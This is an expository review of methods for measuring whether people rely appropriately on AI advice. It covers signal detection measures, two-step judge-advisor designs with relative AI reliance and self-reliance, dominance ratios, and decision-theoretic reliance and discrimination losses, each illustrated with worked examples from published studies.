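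Signal detection theory separates two things that determine how often users accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. It assumes that each prediction gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts every prediction whose impression is above some threshold. Correct predictions tend to give a better impression than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong predictions make, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

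In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to people who receive advice from AI. Their hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that people follow, and their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. A negative c means that they accept advice readily, and a positive c that they tend to reject it.

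The six experts had an H of 11/12 and an F of 7/12, which give a d′ of 1.38 − 0.21 = 1.17 and a c of −0.80. With so few answers, a correction is safer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses the same theory to score people who check AI-assisted work, adds one half to each count and one to each total. Without this correction, a person who caught every error, or none, would have an infinite score. The table below uses the corrected rates for d′ and c.

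| Measure | Six experts | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.70 | −1.77 | 1.77 |

The experts could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but were very ready to accept both. The correction can distort d′ when a test contains many more correct predictions than wrong ones. With 90 correct and 10 wrong, someone who accepts everything gets a corrected d′ of 0.85 without showing any discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses A′, which doesn't assume normal curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. The experts' A′ is 0.79.

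The distinction matters because an explanation could reduce overtrust in two ways. It could help the experts recognise errors, which would raise d′, or it could just make them warier. If their d′ stayed at 1.00 and their c rose to 0, they would accept 31% of the wrong predictions instead of 58%, but would also reject 31% of the correct ones. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) similarly argues that lowering people's willingness to rely on a system makes overtrust less likely, but also makes them rely on it less when it is right. To avoid only the errors, they have to be able to identify reasons not to rely on the system. The survey therefore recommends studying distrust in its own right and not simply as low trust.

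Palod and colleagues' results look rather different with these measures. The values of d′ and c below follow from the acceptance rates they report.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.57 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.64 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
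| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.66 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

They conclude that only the two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer, improved people's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But people who saw the full trace discriminated just as well. They accepted more correct answers and more incorrect ones because their criterion was more lenient. The two-sided explanation is still the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, but its advantage comes from a stricter criterion rather than better discrimination. Each group made only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones, so even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

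Berger and colleagues had much more data, with over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. They concluded that people can't distinguish correct advice from wrong advice well enough. When people's first choice differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's choice in 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. These people rejected too much advice, whereas Löfström's experts accepted too much, and neither group was very good at telling correct advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in discrimination in the 16 conditions in which the AI gave explanations.

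### Tests with more errors than usual

Half the predictions in Löfström's example were wrong, as were half the answers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Few systems that inaccurate would be in use. Palod and colleagues chose the proportion deliberately. If a model is almost always right, people who accept everything will be too, and every explanation will seem to work well. A test with few errors also gives little information about how people respond to them. A participant who judges eight predictions by a 90% accurate model has about a 43% chance of seeing no errors.

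Adding extra errors to a test can reverse the comparison with accepting every prediction. Suppose the six experts accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, but the model was 90% accurate. Out of 100 predictions, they would accept 82.5 of the correct ones and 5.8 of the wrong ones. Their F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.93, while the F1 for accepting everything would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. They would make about 87 right decisions, three fewer than if they had accepted everything. At these rates, they would make more right decisions than accepting everything only if the model were less than 83% accurate. Their balanced accuracy and d′ would not change, since neither depends on how common errors are.

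Signal detection theory also shows how ready a user should be to accept. If both mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to accept a prediction when

(probability of this impression if the prediction is correct) / (probability of this impression if it is wrong) > (1 − p) / p

For a model that is right half the time, the right side is 1, so the user should accept a prediction if correct predictions are more likely than wrong ones to give the impression it gives. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the right side is 1/9, so the user should reject a prediction only if wrong predictions are more than nine times as likely as correct ones to give that impression. If accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a correct one, the right side is multiplied by the ratio of the two harms. With a ratio of nine to one, the right side for the 90% accurate model becomes 1, so its user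 should be as wary as the user of a 50% accurate model whose two kinds of error are equally harmful. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, not just a lenient one.

Under this rule, a user with a d′ of 1 who sets the best possible threshold will be right 69% of the time with a model that is 50% accurate, 19 percentage points more than if they accepted every prediction. With a 90% accurate model, the same user should accept nearly all predictions, including about 96% of the wrong ones, and will be right 90.1% of the time. An explanation that gives users this much discrimination would look very useful in a test where the model is often wrong, but would hardly improve their decisions about an accurate model unless its errors were especially harmful.

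These calculations assume that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer, which may not be true. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) varied the error rate that 165 people saw from an image classifier. The error rate affected their ratings of trust in the system. Example-based explanations did not affect these ratings, but they did make wrong classifications seem more correct. People who see a classifier get half its predictions wrong probably become more suspicious than they would be in practice, particularly if researchers tell them after each trial whether the classifier was right, as Yang and colleagues did.

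It also matters which errors researchers include. Löfström's example used wrong predictions that the program had made with high confidence and left out uncertain predictions, which may be the ones users most need help with. Researchers should report acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions separately, so that others can combine them with a realistic error rate to estimate how people would do in practice.

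### When users don't know

Users in a binary test have to accept or reject every prediction, even when they cannot tell whether it is correct. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, a doctor who is 95% sure it is right and one who is 55% sure would both accept the prediction and get the same score. In practice, the less confident doctor might order a test. False trust in an experiment may therefore come both from people who found a wrong prediction convincing and from people who were guessing. A better explanation might help the first group, while the second may only need a way to postpone the decision.

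Researchers can record some of this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues asked participants after each choice how comfortable they were with it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Löfström suggests letting users state how certain they are and checking whether those figures are well calibrated, but leaves the method to future work. Researchers can also allow a third answer. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether their teammates were people or AI systems and could answer "Not sure". The study calculated d′ only from the definite answers and reported the others separately. Readers need both figures, because someone who answers "Not sure" to every difficult case could otherwise seem very good at discriminating.

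AI advice may affect how often people admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the language model they used got almost every question wrong.

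Without AI, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment and on whether they were paid for accuracy. With AI available, they declined only 1% to 8%, and it made little difference whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100 when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

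In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. Among participants with AI, those who were paid this way gave more correct answers than those who were not, and asked for advice less often when they had the choice. In two of the three experiments, they also declined more often, but far less often than people without AI. In the first of the three, paid participants with AI were right on 17% of questions and declined 2%, which implies an average loss of about 6 cents a question. Those without AI were right on 33% and declined 21%, which implies a loss of about 1 cent.

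A binary test could not have detected this change, because participants in such a test cannot decline to answer. It would have counted the extra wrong answers as false trust, without showing that many of the people who gave them might otherwise have said that they didn't know. But the advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was almost always wrong, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but not whether the same people would have followed good advice more often. They therefore provide no estimate of discrimination. It also remains untested whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

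## Comparing users with what they would have decided alone

When a user's final answer matches correct advice, researchers can't tell whether the user recognised good advice or already held the same opinion. This is Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues' main objection to the binary test in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). For example, a doctor who accepts a correct prediction of "flu" may have settled on flu before seeing it. The binary test counts this as appropriate trust, although the prediction had no effect on the diagnosis.

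The same problem arises when users accept wrong advice. A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction of flu is counted as trusting the classifier too much, but might have made the same diagnosis without it. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters ethically whether bad advice led a competent person into an error or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

### Deciding, seeing the advice and deciding again

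To tell these cases apart, Schemmer and colleagues use the judge-advisor system, a design from psychological research on how people take advice from each other. Participants first decide on their own, then see the AI's advice and either keep or change their answer.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The last column of the table shows how often each combination occurs in an invented example where a user judges 20 cases, each with two possible answers.

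| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Term | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | None | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 0 |
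| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the last four rows, where the advice confirms the user's first answer, for two reasons. If the user keeps that answer, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the user changes it, they have followed neither the advice nor their own first opinion. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration between person and machine, which they consider important but don't try to measure.

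Because of this exclusion, a test of explanations can miss cases where they help. Suppose the doctor and the classifier both think a patient has flu, and both are wrong. The doctor then sees that the classifier based its prediction mainly on sneezing, realises that this was also their own reason, and thinks again. The explanation has done what its designers hoped, but the case falls in the last row and doesn't count.

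The scheme also works best for choices between two options. With ten species of leaf to choose from, the user and the classifier can give different wrong answers, and the measures don't count those disagreements either.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two scores from the first four rows:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

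Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, the user was wrong and the AI right in eight cases, and the user switched to the AI's answer in three of them, so RAIR is 3/8, or 0.375. The user was right and the AI wrong in five cases, and the user kept their own answer in four of them, so RSR is 4/5, or 0.80. This user rarely gave up a correct answer because of bad advice, but rejected most of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

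The binary test gives a different result for the same 20 cases. The AI was right in 14, and the user ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. It was wrong in the other six, and the user ended up disagreeing with it in four. The user therefore made 13 appropriate decisions out of 20, or 65%.

This score depends heavily on the seven cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start. The user would have scored 70% if both had been right in all seven, and 35% if both had been wrong. The user responds to contradiction in the same way in either case, so RAIR and RSR do not change. The binary score still matters to a hospital, which wants to know how many patients get the right diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to how the advice affected the doctor's judgement.

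The two new scores have to be read together. Someone who always switches has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. A user who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.70. The scores add up to 1 for anyone who ignores the quality of the advice, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that the user can tell good advice from bad. In signal detection theory, RAIR is the hit rate among disagreements, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. The switching rates that Berger and colleagues found therefore correspond to an RAIR of 0.34 and an RSR of 0.80.

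*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) adopted both scores and added a single summary figure, the accuracy of the user's final answers when the user and the AI initially disagreed. The user in the example gets 7 of 13 right, or 54%. This figure is easier to report, but it again depends on the mix of cases. The AI was right in 8 of the 13 disagreements, so someone who switched to its answer every time would have scored 62%.

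### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an online experiment that asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The reviews came from a collection of 400 genuine reviews and 400 fakes written by crowd workers. The AI adviser was a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and was 86% accurate. The researchers recruited 200 people and excluded one who failed a check. Of the remaining 199, 100 saw only the classifier's verdict. The other 99 also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had counted towards "fake" or "genuine" and showed roughly how much each mattered.

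After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews without feedback. They read the plain text, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and gave a second answer and rating. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, and didn't tell participants how accurate the classifier was.

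| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance. RAIR rose by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while the small fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). They add that more frequent switching alone can't explain the result, because it would also have lowered RSR significantly.

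The second step in this argument is weak. If the explanations had made people nine points more likely to switch regardless of the advice, RSR would have dropped to about 63%. The observed figure was 69%, but the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about eight points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a drop of that size.

Participants without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, which is almost what random switching would produce. Schemmer and colleagues take this group's RSR of 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but it was high because they kept most of their initial answers, right or wrong. With explanations the two switching rates were 39% and 31%, so people may have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from about 0.04 to 0.23).

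Accuracy rose by 2.45 points between first and final answers for people with explanations and fell by 1.56 for people without them, a significant difference. However, the group with explanations started 1.65 points lower, before anyone had seen any advice, and the groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. Neither group achieved complementary performance, in which person and system together do better than either alone. Both were more accurate than the classifier, which was right about only half of these reviews, but neither improved significantly on its own first answers.

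The explanations had no detectable effect on trust. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to switch to the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews. LIME relies on what readers already know, so the experiment was a hard test for it. LIME might have been more helpful to readers who knew the subject.

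### Three views of appropriate reliance

The two-step design has since become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. In 20 of them, participants decided at least once before seeing the advice. Four studies used a single step, some alongside a two-step experiment.

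Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three groups by the view they use. Ten use the "traditional" view, which is essentially the binary test. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which is measured with RAIR and RSR. The remaining two use the dominance view, which comes from research on medical decisions. This table shows how the traditional and dominance views label the eight combinations.

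| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial reliance |
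| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial under-reliance |

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues introduced the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023) and applied it to four medical case studies. They define dominance as the influence an AI system can have on human judgement. Its negative side, automation bias, leads people to give up correct answers for wrong advice, while its positive side, algorithm appreciation, leads them to give up wrong answers for correct advice.

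"Over-reliance" here means adopting advice that contradicts one's first answer, whether or not the advice is right. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" refer only to whether the final answer is right, so "beneficial over-reliance" is the same as correct AI reliance.

The dominance view replaces the two proportions with two odds ratios, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set beside RAIR and RSR. If N is the total number of cases, then

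Automation bias = [a / (N − a)] / [b / (N − b)]

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [c / (N − c)] / [d / (N − d)]

Here a is the number of correct first answers that the user gave up for wrong advice, and b is the number they kept. c is the number of wrong first answers that the user kept despite correct advice, and d is the number they gave up for it. The user in the example has an automation bias of (1/19) / (4/16) = 0.21 and an aversion of (5/15) / (3/17) = 1.89. An automation bias above 1 means that the user gave up correct first answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them, and an aversion above 1 means that the user kept wrong first answers despite correct advice more often than they gave them up.

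The ratios mostly repeat what RAIR and RSR already show. Automation bias exceeds 1 exactly when RSR is below one half, and aversion exceeds 1 exactly when RAIR is below one half. Unlike RAIR and RSR, the ratios also depend partly on how often the user and the AI agree, because N includes every case. If the user had agreed with the AI on 180 more cases, the ratios would move to 0.25 and 1.68, even though the user would respond to contradiction in the same way.

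*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, defines two simpler measures that seem more useful. Dominance strength is the share of all cases in which the user changed their answer after seeing the advice. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. In the example, the user changed four of 20 answers, three for the better and one for the worse, so strength is 4/20 = 0.20 and orientation is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.50. Multiplying them gives 0.10, which equals the improvement in the user's accuracy, from 11 right answers to 13. An explanation could produce this improvement by making users change their minds more often or by making their changes better, and the two measures show which.

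Campagner and colleagues criticise RAIR and RSR for being conditional rates. Each uses only part of the data, so it has a wider margin of error than a rate based on all cases, and they consider it harder to interpret. They are right about precision, but the odds ratios have the same problem. Although the odds ratios use more cases, their precision still depends mainly on the few cases in which the AI contradicted the user.

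The review also found little agreement on what to report. Sixteen of the 22 studies gave the accuracy of final decisions, 13 gave a measure of over-reliance, ten gave RAIR and nine gave RSR. Over-reliance can also be calculated in ways that give very different figures. The user in the example followed wrong advice twice, which is 10% of all 20 cases, as Yang and colleagues count it, and 33% of the six cases in which the AI was wrong. The advice changed a correct answer in only one of these two cases. That is 20% of the cases in which the user was initially right and the AI was wrong, but 8% by the formula that Raees and Papangelis give, which divides by all 13 disagreements. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before comparing over-reliance across studies.

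### What asking for a first answer does to an experiment

People who have already given an answer may use advice differently from people who see the advice straight away. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the first answer anchored participants in their experiment, which could explain the low RAIR in both groups. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that having people work alone first may reduce over-reliance. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour that the experiment is meant to measure. Two-step experiments probably underestimate how often people would follow bad advice, and overestimate how often they would reject good advice, if the advice appeared together with the case.

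Comparisons between explanation methods are more reliable than the absolute figures because all participants go through the same steps. Random assignment also works well, because participants give a first answer to each case before seeing an explanation for it. However, the explanation that works best for people who have already answered may not work best for people who haven't. A doctor who has already written "bronchitis" will read a list of symptoms pointing to flu as an argument against their own diagnosis, while a doctor with no opinion yet may use the same list to form one.

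Under this design, every change of mind also counts as an effect of the advice. Some people would change their answers on a second look at the case even if they saw nothing new, particularly in a task as uncertain as spotting fake reviews. A control group that answered twice without any advice would show how common this is. The hotel-review experiment had no such group, so some of the switching in both conditions may have been unrelated to the classifier.

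Another drawback is that many cases go unused. In the hotel-review experiment, where first answers were only slightly better than chance, each person's RAIR and RSR were each based on about four reviews. In the worked example, an RSR of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Averages over a hundred people are much more precise, but so few cases give little information about any one user.

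The shortage is worse with skilled users and good systems, because they seldom disagree. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The AI's diagnosis differed from theirs in only 27% of cases, so a test of 30 cases would produce about eight disagreements to divide between the two scores. The clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 72% of disagreements.

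The remaining cases also differ between users. A specialist's wrong first answers tend to come from the hardest cases, while a beginner also gets many easy ones wrong. If the beginner has a higher RAIR than the specialist, it may only be because the beginner's mistakes were easier to recognise.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini try to recover some of the lost information from confidence ratings. They count reliance as appropriate if a clinician becomes more confident after correct advice agrees with a correct diagnosis, or less confident after wrong advice agrees with a wrong one. They can therefore use cases that RAIR and RSR exclude, but they assume that greater confidence in a correct diagnosis is always good, even for a clinician who was already certain.

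How closely the design resembles real work depends on the setting. Some hospitals could use AI for second opinions, in which case clinicians would decide first anyway. Elsewhere, the AI's prediction appears on screen with the patient's record, and nobody writes down a diagnosis first. Requiring people to do so might be unpopular. Buçinca and colleagues tried several interventions, including delaying the AI's input, and the most effective were also the least liked, according to a research summary by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a 2025 paper on clinical decision support, reports that many second-opinion designs have tended to disappoint outside the laboratory. Studies also differ from real work in who takes part, since 20 of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers.

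Researchers can estimate what users would have answered alone instead of asking them first. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a model of unaided decisions from cases that other people have solved without AI. In the simplest version, one group of doctors diagnoses a patient alone and a similar group sees the AI's wrong diagnosis from the start. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second get it right, and wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, then three quarters of the doctors who would have been right alone were still right with the advice, for an RSR of 0.75. The second group doesn't answer before seeing the advice, so no earlier answer can anchor their decisions. But the method gives only an average for the group and can't identify which doctors the advice misled.

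## Comparing users with a rational decision-maker

Suppose a prediction of flu is 95% likely to be right, and a doctor overrules it for no good reason. One time in twenty, the patient will have something else. The binary test and the two-step design would then count the doctor's decision as good judgement, because both score a choice by whether the prediction was correct. In the same cases, they would count a second doctor, who sensibly accepts every such prediction, as over-reliant.

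Scoring by hindsight can penalise the best available policy. Suppose a doctor and a classifier disagree in 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The classifier is 95% likely to be right in each case, and nothing distinguishes the cases where it is wrong. A doctor who always switches to the classifier's diagnosis will be right about 95 times but have a relative self-reliance of 0. Keeping their own diagnosis in a random 20 cases would raise that score to about 0.20 but reduce the number of correct diagnoses to about 77.

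Raees and Papangelis consider it inappropriate to follow every suggestion from an accurate system, since users who do so are merely complying. But users who can't tell which suggestions are wrong can't do better than following them all.

Luck evens out over many decisions, so the total number of correct decisions is a fair way to rank users. Hindsight misleads researchers when they use it to label individual choices as over-reliance or under-reliance, or when they treat a perfect score as attainable.

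### What the user could have known

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. They object that nobody can apply it until the result is known, and that it can require different decisions in cases the decision-maker cannot tell apart. Suppose an AI gives the same recommendation for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and not in the other.

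They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, under which a person should follow the AI when it is expected to do better than them. Someone who is unsure and is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI later proves wrong. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) applies the same principle to any experiment on decisions. In its example, someone who takes an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast has not made a mistake just because it stays dry.

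Outcome grading also doesn't measure what people do after rejecting a prediction. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

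The strategy-graded standard depends on the information behind the expectation. People who consider only past performance will always follow whichever has the better record, the AI or their own judgment, so they can never do better than that one alone. They can do better by considering the case itself, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. They can also learn from the recommendation. If an AI rarely gives false positives, its user can accept positive results and check negative ones.

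Fok and Weld think that explanations rarely help unless they let the user verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, because an explanation can also help by correlating with other things, such as the model's errors. For example, a doctor might learn that a flu classifier is wrong more often when its prediction rests on a single symptom. The doctor would then know to doubt those predictions, even without being able to verify any of them.

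To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need probabilities that don't come from the user's own beliefs. Otherwise, a doctor who ignores an excellent classifier because they wrongly believe it is useless would be judged to have acted appropriately. Fok and Weld acknowledge that poor estimates of relative accuracy can make decisions worse.

### When to accept a single prediction

With a probability in hand, the right choice follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a prediction is correct, given everything the user could know. Let c₁ be the cost of following an erroneous prediction and c₂ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, and rejecting has an expected cost of pc₂. Accepting is cheaper when

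(1 − p)c₁ < pc₂

which rearranges to

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold for accepting a prediction is one half. Suppose instead that treating pneumonia as flu does nine times as much harm as ordering an unnecessary test for someone with flu. The threshold is then 0.9, so the doctor should reject a prediction of flu that is 85% likely to be right. Judged in hindsight, rejecting such predictions would count as under-reliance 85% of the time. The rule is equivalent to the one from signal detection theory, but it starts from the probability that the prediction is right after the user has taken their own impression of the case into account.

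The probability that a classifier is right when it disagrees with the user is usually different from its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and a doctor 85% accurate on a choice between two diagnoses, and their errors are unrelated. The classifier is right and the doctor wrong in 13.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 8.5%. When they disagree, the classifier is therefore right 61% of the time. The doctor should switch to the classifier's diagnosis if wrongly switching and wrongly refusing to switch are equally harmful. If wrongly switching is twice as harmful, the doctor should not switch, because the classifier would have to be right at least 67% of the time.

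The cost of rejecting a correct prediction depends on what the user does next. Someone who goes on to solve the case correctly has lost only time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, build this into their threshold. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs m, and solving the case without the AI costs e in effort. A user who is right with probability a when working alone should accept a prediction if its probability of being correct is at least

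a − e / (1 + m)

A user who is 90% accurate alone, with m = 1 and e = 0.2, should accept predictions that are at least 80% likely to be right. If the penalty for a mistake, m, is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 88%, because saving effort matters less when mistakes are more serious.

Users may also face penalties that the experimenter has not counted. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a worker who disagrees with an AI should switch to its answer if their confidence in their own is below the AI's accuracy. But if the AI is 80% accurate and relying on it carries a penalty worth ten percentage points of accuracy, the worker will keep any answer they are more than 70% sure of. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would call this under-reliance, although the worker has responded rationally to the penalty.

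### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real users with a rational decision-maker over a whole set of cases. They wanted to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 two-way choices, and a user accepts 76 of the correct predictions and 18 of the wrong ones. The user makes 78 right decisions, two fewer than the AI, and so seems to have relied on it too little. But 18 of the user's 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong predictions, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

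Guo and colleagues treat the user as choosing between two recommendations, the AI's and the user's own first answer. They then calculate five quantities:

1. The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the user chose the AI's answer.
2. The **rational baseline**, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher.
3. The **rational benchmark**, R, is the expected score of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better one. This person's reliance level is the appropriate one. Users above it over-rely on the AI, and users below it under-rely.
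4. The **mis-reliant benchmark**, Rₘ, is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the user did, but in the cases where it has the greatest advantage.
5. The **behavioural performance**, B, is the user's actual score.

The user's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

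Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. Both are divided by the most that a rational person could gain over the baseline by deciding case by case whether to follow the AI. The two losses add up to 1 for a user who only matches the baseline, and to less than 1 for a user who beats it.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree ten times on questions with two possible answers. The AI is right in six of these cases, and a fully informed user could tell which. The benchmark is then ten right decisions, the baseline is six, and the difference is four. The table shows the results for four users.

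| User | Times the user followed the AI | Times the AI was right when followed | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it the right number of times | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows it | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it slightly too often | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follows it only when certain | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 0 |

The user in the top row followed the AI six times, as a rational person would, and so has no reliance loss. But two of those six answers were wrong, and the user also rejected two correct ones. Following only the six correct answers would have produced ten right decisions instead of six at the same reliance level, which gives a discrimination loss of 4/4, or 1. The user who always followed the AI also made six right decisions, but that user's errors came from relying on it too often. An explanation that made people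 more sceptical might help that user, but the user in the top row needs one that shows which answers to doubt.

In this example the benchmark gives the same result as hindsight, because a fully informed user could have known every answer. Suppose instead that the AI is 90% likely to be right in five of the disagreements and 30% likely in the other five. The best policy, following the AI in the first five cases and ignoring it in the rest, gives an average of eight right decisions. A user who does this has no loss of either kind, but would average 0.5 errors of over-reliance and 1.5 of under-reliance if judged by hindsight.

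Measuring losses in terms of the score also gives less weight to mistakes that hardly matter. If the AI is 51% likely to be right and the user 49%, keeping one's own answer barely lowers the expected score. A measure that only counts acceptances would not distinguish this from ignoring an AI that was almost certainly right.

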